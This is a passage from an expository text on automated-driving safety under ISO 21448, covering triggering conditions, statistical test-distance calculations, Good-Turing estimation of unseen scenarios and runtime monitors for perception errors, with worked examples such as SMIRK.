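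Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, examined a trajectory planner for German motorways. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner predicts the car's movement over the next six seconds and chooses the steering and acceleration that best balance progress and comfort while avoiding collisions. The researchers applied seven of the standard's methods and identified 40 triggering conditions, some with several variants, and 14 functional insufficiencies. For example, the planner did not account for the rule that German drivers in a traffic jam must form a lane for ambulances.

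One insufficiency follows directly from the six-second horizon. If a traffic jam lies just beyond it, the planner does not react, and by the time the jam comes within the horizon the car may be unable to stop. Conrad and Schildbach therefore limit the speed to what the car can lose in six seconds:

$$v_{\max} = 6\,\text{s} \times a,$$

where $a$ is the braking the road allows. A speed of 130 km/h requires about 6 m/s², which a dry road provides. On the most slippery surface in the original specification, the tyres could manage only about 1.5 m/s², and the limit would be 32 km/h. The researchers also raised the minimum temperature for using the planner from −20 °C to +4 °C to exclude snow and ice. Other changes include special modes for situations such as a wrong-way driver, and a backup planner that ignores comfort and traffic rules when the main planner finds no safe path.

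The planner and the controller that carries out its plans could work against each other and make the car oscillate. To prevent this, Conrad and Schildbach keep the first four steps of each plan fixed, which delays the car's reaction to a sudden obstacle by 200 milliseconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 7 metres in that time. They consider the delay acceptable because human drivers typically take 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react.

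The analysis assumes that the planner receives correct information about the road. Direct sunlight is on the list because it can hide lane markings, but it is unclear whether it would affect the planner or only other parts of the car. The researchers planned to simulate extreme values of wind, friction and other quantities only in pairs, with everything else at its normal value. They had not yet run these simulations, so many of the 40 conditions are still candidates.

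Hodge, Paterson and Alexander used language models for a guided search in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026). They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in the right order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model designed a layout, a second criticised it, and the first revised it. The robot then attempted the layout 50 times. If it succeeded in 45 or fewer attempts, hit more than 24 obstacles in total, or reached on average less than three-quarters of the tiles, the first model produced similar layouts. Otherwise, the model tried something different.

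The researchers compared 512 layouts from this process with 512 from each of two random generators, with 25,600 attempts per method. The language models' layouts led to more collisions and fewer successes but covered a narrower range. The models often produced patterns such as circles and barriers, and usually included the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. Hodge and colleagues recommend using random generation for breadth and the models for difficult cases.

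More obstacles make any layout harder, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from clever layouts. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the models' layouts also contained more than the 10 obstacles allowed, so failures in those layouts are not evidence of failure under the specified conditions. The experiment shows that such a search can run on a single laptop, but a robot among stationary obstacles is a much simpler case than a car in traffic.

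Hodge and colleagues also used the models' written descriptions to identify triggering conditions. The descriptions of two of the three worst layouts mentioned dense obstacles near the centre, where the robot starts, but the third description mentioned fewer obstacles there. An engineer would need to vary the obstacles systematically to find out what caused the failures.

### Objections to the diagram

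The four areas divide scenarios into hazardous and not hazardous, but the same scenario can end well one time and badly the next. In the robot's worst layout, 28 of the 50 attempts succeeded, 15 ran out of time and 7 ended at the wrong tile. Hodge and colleagues define a triggering condition as a layout in which the robot violates a safety requirement at any moment, so whether a layout counts as one can depend on how many times someone tries it. On a road, small differences in timing and light similarly make the outcome vary.

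A defender of the diagram can reply that "not hazardous" means the risk meets an acceptance criterion, not that the scenario is harmless. Area 1 then contains the scenarios whose risk is acceptably low, and area 2 those whose risk is too high. This reading is sensible, but it requires developers to estimate a failure rate before they can assign a scenario to an area. Even 50 attempts without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent.

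Which area a situation falls in also depends on how finely developers divide scenarios. Suppose a car meets 10,000 pedestrians crossing by day, 100 of them in front of a low sun. It fails once in 100 low-sun crossings and once in 100,000 of the others, or about once in 9,100 crossings overall. If the limit is one failure in 1,000, "pedestrian crossing by day" belongs in area 1, while "pedestrian crossing in front of a low sun" belongs in area 2. No two real scenes are identical, so a developer who divided scenarios finely enough would have to call every future scene unknown.

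Becker and colleagues found little guidance on the right level of detail for describing triggering conditions. ISO's 2019 document gives both a very general example, road conditions that cause misleading radar echoes, and a very specific one, heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. One expert they interviewed worked at a company that uses both levels. The level of detail affects the counts in applied studies, since an analyst can turn one triggering condition into five by listing five kinds of faded lane marking.

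The total risk does not depend on the division. If $p_i$ is how often per hour a car meets scenario $i$, and $h_i$ is the probability of harm when it does, the expected number of harmful events per hour is

$$R = \sum_i p_i\,h_i.$$

Splitting a scenario into parts does not change this sum, because the contributions of the parts add up to that of the whole. A defender can therefore treat the areas as a way to organise the search and base the decision to release the car on $R$. This answers the objection for known scenarios, but developers know neither $p_i$ nor $h_i$ for unknown ones and have to estimate the combined contribution of those scenarios in some other way.

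It is also unclear whose knowledge makes a scenario "known". Uber's drivers knew that people in Tempe crossed away from crosswalks, but the software's designers had not provided for it. A supplier may know about a weakness that the car maker does not. Conrad and Schildbach deal with this by listing what the rest of the car must do if it uses their planner, such as detecting wrong-way drivers. Companies could similarly count a scenario as known only once it is in the safety documentation and someone is responsible for it. That rule would help engineers organise their work but would be a poor way to judge a company's conduct, because a company could keep a scenario "unknown" by not writing it down.

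Finally, a scenario can move back from known to unknown. When engineers retrain a detector on images with glare, they change parameters that also affect how it handles every other image. The detector may now recognise the woman in front of the sun but miss a child in the shade whom the previous version found. Strictly speaking, retraining makes every scenario unknown until someone repeats the test, because the old results came from a different detector. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for modifications in general and note that developers may have to restart their search for unknown scenarios after a change.

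The practical response is to keep every known scenario in a library and rerun them all after each change. Hodge and colleagues recommend retesting a retrained robot on both the old difficult layouts and new ones. Rerunning the library in a simulator takes little effort, so developers can easily restore their knowledge of those scenarios. Repeating a million kilometres of test drives after every software update is impractical, so the evidence those drives provided about unknown scenarios is much harder to replace.

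## Estimating the risk from conditions nobody has seen

Developers cannot add up the risk from unknown scenarios one by one. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains, ISO 21448 therefore relies on statistical tests to show that this risk is low enough. The size of an area in the standard's diagram of scenarios represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so a company could discover hundreds of new scenarios and still miss the one that poses the greatest risk.

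The most direct test is to drive the car a long way in ordinary traffic and count what goes wrong. Testers don't need to know the triggering conditions in advance, because if the test routes resemble customers' driving, the car will encounter those conditions about as often as customers will.

### How far to drive without a failure

Suppose that a car causes harm at an average rate of $\mu$ events per kilometre, and that the events are independent of each other. The number of events $k$ in a distance $d$ then follows a Poisson distribution:

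$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu d}(\mu d)^k}{k!}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(0) = e^{-\mu d}.$$

Let $A_H$ be the highest tolerable rate of harm. The developers want a test that a car at or above this rate would rarely pass. If they want confidence $C$, such a car may have a chance of at most $1-C$ of finishing without an event:

$$e^{-A_H d} \leq 1 - C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \geq \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{A_H}.$$

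For 95 per cent confidence, the car must drive about three times the tolerable average distance between events, because $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3. If the limit is one harmful event per 10 million kilometres, the test takes about 30 million kilometres. A hundred test cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year would need about three years.

Developers can also allow one or two events, as long as they decide this before the test begins. The distances for the same limit, in millions of kilometres, are:

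| Confidence | No events allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 11 | 23 | 35 |
| 90% | 23 | 39 | 53 |
| 95% | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| 99% | 46 | 66 | 84 |

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that ISO 21448 uses a 67 per cent confidence level in its example but does not require any particular level. Choosing 99 per cent instead makes the test about four times as long.

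A pass at 95 per cent confidence means that an unacceptable car would pass at most one time in 20, not that the car is 95 per cent likely to meet the limit. Cars that meet the limit can also easily fail. A car twice as safe as required has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 30 million kilometres without an event, and a car ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance.

If an event happens during a test that allows none, the car has failed. Driving on to 47 million kilometres and applying the rule for one event would give the car a second chance to pass by luck. A car exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the developers must start a new test, after changing the system if the event was serious enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that any other change to the software also requires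 a new test.

For deaths, which are much rarer than injuries, the test distances become impractical. A study by RAND, a US research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a fatality, or about 5 billion miles in the more realistic case where it has some fatal accidents. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) later compared several statistical methods with RAND's study. The methods gave different distances, but all were prohibitively high.

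### Counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm

Most unwanted braking injures nobody, so a car will brake for no reason far more often than it causes an injury by doing so. Developers can therefore save distance by testing for the braking. An annex to ISO 21448 does this by splitting the acceptance criterion into four factors:

$$A_H = R_{HB} \times P_{E|HB} \times P_{C|E} \times P_{S|C}.$$

$R_{HB}$ is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. $P_{E|HB}$ is the probability of exposure, meaning that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it could cause harm. $P_{C|E}$ is the probability that nobody can then control the outcome, and $P_{S|C}$ is the probability that the result is severe enough to count.

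For example, suppose that another vehicle is following closely in 20 per cent of cases of unwanted braking, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in 25 per cent of those, and that 20 per cent of the collisions injure someone. Together, 1 per cent of unwanted braking ends in harm ($0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.01$). With the same limit of one harmful event per 10 million kilometres, the tolerable rate of unwanted braking is

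$$R_{HB} = \frac{1/10{,}000{,}000}{0.01} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \text{ per km}.$$

The car now has to drive only 300,000 kilometres without braking for no reason, which is a hundredth of the original distance.

The developers still need a basis for the limit. In ISO's example, an emergency brake may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developers calculate that rate by dividing the number of such collisions in a year by the distance that all vehicles travelled. Betschinske and colleagues note that this limit is strict in one respect, because most unwanted braking does not lead to a collision, but lenient in another, because it ignores the rear-end collisions that an emergency brake cannot prevent. Developers can add a safety factor to make the limit stricter.

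ISO also accepts other justifications for a limit, such as that a new system is at least as good as the one it replaces, or that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Putze and colleagues found that the standard's binding requirements don't oblige a developer to quantify the risk. The standard's examples promote numerical limits, but a purely qualitative evaluation can also comply.

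### Problems with the decomposition

The figure of 300,000 kilometres assumes that 1 per cent of unwanted braking ends in harm. If the true share is 3 per cent, a car that passes the test may cause three harmful events per 10 million kilometres, and the test would not reveal this. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the formula does not include the uncertainty in these probabilities. A developer's reported 95 per cent confidence therefore applies only to the rate of unwanted braking.

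Putze and colleagues raise three further objections. One is that the notation should make the probability of a severe injury depend on everything that came before it, not only on the loss of control. For example, a collision after hard braking is likely to be worse than one after gentle braking, so the formula should use $P_{S|C,E,HB}$ instead of $P_{S|C}$.

They also object that the formula accounts for only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. If a car can injure people by braking for no reason or by swerving, and each behaviour alone reaches the tolerable rate, the total risk is twice the limit.

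Their most serious objection is that ISO's example treats the probabilities as known from field data, when they can depend on the system under test. A system that operates only in traffic jams or drives mostly on motorways will be behind a lorry more often than the average car. Even accurate data from human drivers may therefore give the wrong exposure.

Putze and colleagues propose an upper bound that adds up all the known ways in which a harm $H$ can arise:

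$$P(H) \leq \sum_{E,B,T} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T).$$

Here $T$ is a triggering condition, $B$ a hazardous behaviour and $E$ a hazardous event. The sum counts an accident twice if two chains of causes occur together, so it can exceed the true probability, but overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

Their example of the lorry with ice on its roof shows why the sum matters. Suppose the limit is 15 injuries per billion hours of driving. An automated car follows such a lorry once in 1,000 hours, fails to increase its distance nine times out of ten, and ice falls one time in 1,000. If one fall in 100 injures someone, this chain contributes 9 injuries per billion hours. The falling ice, which occurs once in a million hours, may also trigger a poor evasive manoeuvre. If it does so half the time, with another vehicle alongside in 20 per cent of those cases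 and an injury in 10 per cent of those, this second chain contributes another 10. Each chain is within the limit, but the total of 19 exceeds it.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* reports that ISO also requires developers to account for the dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. For example, children walk to school when the winter sun is low, so the two coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

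The inequality clearly improves on ISO's formula, but it covers only harm from chains that the developers have identified, so it omits unknown triggering conditions. The test drive of 300,000 kilometres does include them, since it counts unwanted braking whatever the cause. The more finely developers break down the risk to reduce the test distance, the more they rely on having identified every chain that leads to harm.

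### Ten ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving.

| Approach | How it could save distance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count hazardous behaviour instead of harm | It is more frequent | The probability of harm may depend on the system |
| Count an earlier warning sign | It is more frequent still | The link to hazardous behaviour may differ between systems |
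| Test redundant parts separately | Each part can meet a weaker target | The parts may share a weakness |
| Accept less certainty | The formula gives a shorter distance | The evidence is weaker |
| Sequential testing | Developers check results as they arrive | It rarely shortens a test without events |
| Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge counts as evidence | No standard method turns that knowledge into numbers |
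| Drive difficult routes | Problems occur more often | Nobody has shown how to convert the results to ordinary driving |
| Extreme value analysis | Developers extrapolate from near misses | The result depends on how they measure a near miss |
| Replay recorded drives | Old data are reusable | New sensors would have recorded something different |
| Scenario-based testing | Chosen scenarios replace ordinary driving | No accepted threshold defines sufficient coverage |

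They found that none of the ten methods can fully replace road tests. They include "accept less certainty" for completeness but do not consider it a proper method, since it gives weaker evidence rather than the same evidence more efficiently.

One of the more promising ideas is to use warning signs. Emergency braking software predicts a collision before it brakes, and many false predictions never lead to braking. Suppose the tolerable rate of unwanted braking is one per 100,000 kilometres. If the developers replay recordings from earlier cars and find about 370 false predictions, none of which makes the new software brake, they can be 97.5 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of false predictions lead to braking. They must still show that the new car makes fewer than one false prediction per 1,000 kilometres. If it actually makes one every 2,000, about 16,000 kilometres of driving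 would typically be enough to show this with 97.5 per cent confidence. Together, the two results would give at least 95 per cent confidence that unwanted braking is within the tolerable rate.

The method reduces the driving needed only if the developers can use old recordings. Collecting the 370 false predictions with the new car would take 740,000 kilometres of driving, more than twice as much as the direct test. If the developers use old recordings, they must show that the false predictions in them resemble those the new car will make. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct the estimate if the two sets differ.

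Sequential testing shortens tests less than its reputation suggests. Its main advantage is that developers can continue a test after an event instead of starting again. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99 per cent confidence and with no events, a sequential test would be shorter than the ordinary test only if developers accepted a chance of about 92 per cent or more that it would reject a car that is good enough.

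Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the developers believe about the rate before the test. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the same 30 million kilometres as before. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the distance to about 19 million. This difference comes entirely from the choice of prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a more cautious Bayesian method that could make the distance feasible if developers already have strong grounds for confidence. But small software changes can alter the software's behaviour considerably, so experience with an earlier version may not justify that confidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until an accepted alternative exists.

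Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the most dangerous moments in a drive and extends it to estimate how often collisions would happen. It gave collision rates consistent with accident statistics in earlier studies that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed, and it needed much less driving than the direct test. The method can extrapolate only along a measure the developers have chosen, such as the distance to the car ahead. If the car never detects a pedestrian, its own measurements may show no near miss.

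The researchers acknowledge that the ratings in their review are their own judgement. The supplier Continental funded the work and would benefit from shorter tests, which makes the unfavourable conclusion more credible. Industry guidance has not resolved the problem either. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft ISO document according to which about the same amount of test driving is appropriate for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems, although the formula would require far more.

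### Good-Turing estimation

A test drive measures how often the car behaves hazardously. Developers may also want to know how much of the traffic their data have missed. In 1953, I. J. Good built on an idea of Alan Turing's and published a method for estimating this "missing mass", the total probability of all types that have not yet appeared in a sample.

The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the number of observations, $n$:

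$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

We can see why this works by removing each observation in turn and checking whether it would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. It would have if its type appears exactly once in the data, so there are $f_1$ surprises in $n$ attempts.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give the mathematical reason. A type with probability $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ independent observations with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types $x$ and dividing by $n$ gives the average value of the estimate:

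$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that an observation belongs to a type absent from $n-1$ others. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a sample of $n-1$ observations rather than $n$, and the difference is negligible when $n$ is large.

Suppose a company has sorted 50,000 encounters with other road users and objects into types, and 25 types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is $25/50{,}000$, or 0.05 per cent. At that rate, a fleet with a million encounters a day would have about 500 such encounters daily. The count of 25 could easily have been 15 or 35 by chance, so a reasonable range is 300 to 700.

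These 500 encounters may involve fewer than 500 new types, since the same unseen type can occur several times. Many of them are also not dangerous, since they belong in area 4.

The size of the fleet also matters for single scenario types. Betschinske and colleagues mention a related method for calculating the probability that a dataset has missed a scenario type of a given frequency. If a type makes up one encounter in 50,000, the probability that it is absent from 50,000 independent encounters is $(1-1/50{,}000)^{50{,}000}$, or 37 per cent, yet the fleet would meet it about 20 times a day.

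Unlike the total risk, the missing mass depends on how finely the company divides its types. If it divides "cyclist" by clothing, luggage and weather, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Two companies can compare their figures only if they use the same types.

### Blind-spot mass

A single example may not be enough to train or test a detector. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea from unseen types to rarely seen ones. They define

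$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\},$$

where $N_n(x)$ is the number of times type $x$ appears in the data and $\tau$ is the number of examples that developers consider sufficient. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 1$, blind-spot mass is the missing mass.

Accuracy then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Acc} = (1-B_n(\tau))\,\text{Acc}_{\text{sup}} + B_n(\tau)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}.$$

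$\text{Acc}_{\text{sup}}$ is the accuracy on types with enough examples, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}$ is the accuracy on the rest. This is the same kind of weighted average as in the day and night driving example, where the overall score was high despite poor results in the dark. Pal and colleagues call it a ceiling on accuracy, but it limits accuracy only if the detector does badly on rare types. A detector that generalises well may recognise a type of vehicle it has never seen.

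Pal and colleagues tested the measure on motion data from wearable sensors and on the records of 275 hospital admissions. With a threshold of five examples, blind-spot mass was about 95 per cent in both datasets. They take this agreement as a sign that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The hospital data consist of only 275 admissions sorted by diagnosis code, so it is unsurprising that most codes appear fewer than five times. The 95 per cent figure for the wearable sensors depends on how finely the data are divided, in this case by movement, orientation and intensity. When they are divided by activity alone, walking has 307 examples and even falling backwards has 122, so neither would be in the blind spot.

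Pal and colleagues present Good-Turing estimation as the basis of the measure, but they calculate their results using each type's share of the sample as its probability, which gives every unseen type a probability of zero. At a threshold of one, the estimated missing share would always be zero. The measure can still show developers which known types need more data, but for the unseen part they should use the Good-Turing estimate, $f_1/n$.

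### When observations are not independent

Good-Turing estimation assumes independent observations, but driving data are rarely independent. A camera that records ten images a second takes 50,000 images in about 83 minutes. Because each pedestrian appears in dozens of consecutive images, hardly any type of pedestrian appears in exactly one image. An engineer who counts every image as a separate encounter will therefore conclude that almost nothing is missing from the data.

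*Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) shows how large this error can be. In its example, a process draws labels at random from an enormous set and outputs each one at least twice in a row. Only the first and last labels in the record can then appear just once, because the record may cut off their runs. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore at most $2/n$ for $n$ observations, and it shrinks toward zero as the data grow. But if each label appears two to four times in a row, the true chance that the next observation is new stays at about one in three.

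Their solution is to leave out a window of observations. When the method checks whether an observation would have been new, it also ignores the next few. In the example, the first appearance of a label counts as new because the window leaves out the repetitions that follow. Later appearances do not count, because the first one is still in the data. The method therefore correctly counts one surprise per label. With a window of one observation, it is identical to Good-Turing estimation.

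*Just Wing It* (2024) introduced an earlier version that leaves out observations on both sides and estimates how likely an observation from the same process at an unrelated time is to be new. In the example with repeated labels, nearly every such observation would be new, whereas the next observation is new only a third of the time. A company that wants to know what its fleet will encounter on other days needs the estimate for an unrelated time, since the next image in the same video will mostly show the same street.

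In simulations, Nakul and colleagues found that too short a window left a large error, while too long a window did little harm. They also proved that dependence between observations reduces the effective amount of data. If observations remain related for about 100 steps, a million of them provide roughly as much information as 10,000 independent ones. The simulations used artificial sequences, and the theory assumes that the process generating the data does not change over time. A company that collects all its data in summer would still underestimate the risk from unseen conditions in winter, whatever window it uses.

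### Long tails

How well developers can estimate the missing mass also depends on how quickly types become rarer. In a heavy-tailed distribution, many very rare types together account for a substantial share of encounters. In a light-tailed one, such as a geometric distribution in which each type is half as common as the one before, the rare types together account for almost none.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can estimate the missing mass accurately in relative terms for every possible distribution. Relative accuracy is what matters here, because an estimate of 0.01 per cent is only 0.04 percentage points below a true value of 0.05 per cent, but it would lead a company to expect 100 unfamiliar encounters a day instead of 500.

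The proof compares two light-tailed distributions that differ only in how they divide the probability between certain pairs of rare types. Both can produce the same sample, in which one type of a pair has appeared and the other has not. Any method must then give the same estimate for both distributions, although the missing mass is 40 per cent larger in one of them. The proof guarantees only a very small probability of this failure, so it does not show that estimates are usually this far off. But it does show that data alone cannot guarantee an accurate estimate, so developers need to assume something about the tail.

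Good-Turing estimation works for heavy tails, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) shows that its accuracy is close to the best any method can achieve. Accuracy can still improve slowly, because the best possible relative error shrinks no faster than about $n^{-\alpha/2}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, describes the tail. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

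Heavy tails make the missing mass easier to estimate but harder to reduce. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the missing mass falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the company with 50,000 encounters would need about 5 million to cut its unfamiliar encounters from 500 a day to 50. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios before release may be economically infeasible.

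### Frequency and severity

Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not measure risk, because it leaves out how likely an unfamiliar encounter is to injure someone. The fleet's 500 unfamiliar encounters a day might involve oddly shaped litter bins, or one of them might be a child hiding in a box. For the same missing mass, the fleet would injure five people a day on average if each encounter had a one in 100 chance of injuring someone, but only one person about every five and a half years if the chance were one in a million.

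Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by how serious an error on it would be. In their example with the wearable sensors, falls get a weight of 1 and walking a weight of 0.2, so missing data on falls count for more. This helps with rare types that developers already know about, but they can't assign a weight to a type nobody has seen.

The types seen once give developers some indication of how the car will handle unseen types. Good-Turing reasoning also works with weights. If $w(x)$ is the probability that the car behaves hazardously when it meets type $x$, then the sum of $w(x)$ over the types seen once, divided by $n$, estimates the rate of hazardous behaviour in encounters with unseen types. The company could recreate its 25 types on a test track and record how the car reacts. It would have to use a version of the detector that was not trained on those examples, because unseen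 types will not have been in the training data either.

But twenty-five types are a small sample. If the car handled all of them correctly, and the developers treated them as a random sample of unfamiliar encounters, they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the car mishandles fewer than about 11 per cent of such encounters. For the fleet, that could mean 55 cases of hazardous behaviour a day.

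## Catching a misperception while the system runs

Testing cannot reveal every hazardous scenario before release, so some cars will misread scenes after they are sold. Developers therefore add runtime monitors, which check the perception software's output as the car drives and raise an alarm when it looks unreliable. A monitor has no correct answer to compare the output with, so it has to use indirect signs of error.

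### Signs of an unreliable reading

The cheapest sign is the detector's own confidence. If $p_k(x)$ is its confidence in label $k$ for image $x$, a monitor can calculate an anomaly score,

$$A(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x),$$

and reject the image when the score is above a threshold. The score is high for a figure at dusk that could be a pedestrian or a post. But it is only about 0.02 for the deer described earlier, which a detector with no label for deer took for a cyclist.

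Developers can also train several networks separately and compare their answers. Each network starts from different random parameters, so where the training data don't determine the answer, the networks tend to learn different rules and disagree. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

Both methods are indirect ways of doing out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs that differ too much from the training data. A more direct way is to measure the difference. Before a network chooses a label, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x)$. If $\mu$ is the average of these features over the training images and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance

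$$D(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

is large when the image has an unusual combination of features. Another option is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less well, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning.

Other checks use information from outside a single image. If the radar reports an obstacle where the camera software reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The system can also check whether a movement is physically possible. A pedestrian who appears to move 5 metres between frames taken a tenth of a second apart would be running at 180 km/h, so the software has probably confused two people.

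| Check | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Ambiguous or partly hidden objects | Objects that strongly resemble the wrong label |
| Disagreement among models | Scenes with few training examples | Errors that all the models learned from the same data |
| Distance from the training data | New kinds of vehicle, unusual weather | Familiar features in a misleading arrangement |
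| Reconstruction error | Unusual shapes and textures | Plain images that are easy to rebuild, such as thick fog |
| Disagreement between sensors | Glare, flat pictures of people, radar ghosts | Conditions that affect all the sensors |
| Physical plausibility | Sudden jumps, disappearances and changes of label | Wrong readings that stay the same |

The hardest case to catch is a familiar-looking input that the detector misreads with high confidence. The bus-stop picture of a walking child mentioned earlier can pass almost every check in the table. The detector's confidence is high, other networks give the same result, the features match those of a real child, and an autoencoder reconstructs the picture easily. A child standing still is physically plausible too. Only a sensor that measures depth, such as lidar, would show that the picture is flat.

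A missed pedestrian can be hard to catch because a detector that finds nobody gives no confidence score for the person it missed. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input is unusual, which is only loosely related to whether the detector is wrong. If the training data include plenty of night scenes, a dark street will not look unusual, even if the detector often misses people there.

Comparing sensors helps most in such cases, but the car still has to select which sensor to rely on, and current models did this poorly in the bad-weather tests by Yan and colleagues.

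An older experiment shows how unreliable the other checks can be. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* compared three monitors on four networks trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. One monitor uses the anomaly score above. Another, ODIN, first alters each image slightly, in a way meant to affect familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. The third, OpenMax, compares the network's response with its typical responses to training images and can assign some probability to "unknown". The researchers set each monitor's threshold to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images, then measured how many familiar ones it wrongly rejected.

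| Unfamiliar images | Familiar images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| Other everyday photographs | 46 to 72 per cent |
| House numbers | 10 to 67 per cent |
| Random noise | 0.5 to 99.8 per cent |

With the VGG16 network, all three monitors usually scored random noise as more familiar than real photographs. For the other three networks, the everyday photographs were the hardest to catch, probably because they most resembled the training images. None of the data came from driving, and newer networks may do better. But an unfamiliar object on a road usually appears in an otherwise ordinary scene, so the image is more like the everyday photographs than like noise.

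### SMIRK: a detector with a monitor around it

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* documents a complete example. SMIRK is an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians on country roads. It runs only in a simulator, and its developers have published the code and the safety case. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a camera-based detector looks for a pedestrian where the radar found the object. A monitor that the developers call a safety cage then rejects input that does not resemble the training data. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the input, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

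SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian is there, for example because it mistakes a traffic cone for a person. They rated this second hazard as slightly less severe but much harder to control, because a driver has no chance to counteract sudden full braking.

The performance requirements are therefore stricter for ghosts. The detector may miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it may produce false detections in at most 0.1 per cent of images. If a cone stays on a collision course for two seconds, the detector processes 20 images of it. If errors were independent and one were enough to trigger the brakes, the chance of braking for the cone could still be 2 per cent.

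Another requirement limits errors over time. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the detector must miss a pedestrian no more than once. A detector that missed the pedestrian in 7 per cent of images, with each miss independent of the others, would fail because it would miss more than once in about 4 per cent of sequences.

The safety cage is meant to prevent ghost braking, so SMIRK does not brake when the cage rejects an input. This suits a Level 1 system with a driver who is watching the road. But if the cage rejects a real pedestrian in an unusual costume, it causes a miss. In a robotaxi, it would be dangerous to ignore strange objects on a collision course by default.

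SMIRK's developers also found that using a simulator especially limits the value of the negative examples, which are images of things other than pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects that someone has modelled, but the safety cage would have to reject anything that might turn up on a real road.

### The false-alarm problem

Misreadings are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a car misreads one frame in 10,000, and that its monitor catches 95 per cent of the misreadings but also flags 1 per cent of good frames. In a million frames, there are 100 misreadings, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good frames. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

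$$P(\text{misread} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\text{ per cent}.$$

At ten frames a second, a million frames cover about 28 hours of driving. The monitor would raise an alarm every ten seconds on average, and more than 99 in 100 would be false. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one good frame in 10,500. If it wrongly flagged 46 per cent of good frames, the best result for everyday photographs in the experiment above, only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real.

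Developers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds. Waiting for the third alarm takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. False alarms are not independent, so runs of three start more often than the one good frame in a million that independence would imply. For example, a van with an unusual paint job may set off the monitor in every frame until it turns off the road.

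It is usually better to run the monitor only when an error would matter. SMIRK does this by waiting until the radar detects an object on a collision course. If the detector misread one in 100 of those frames, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

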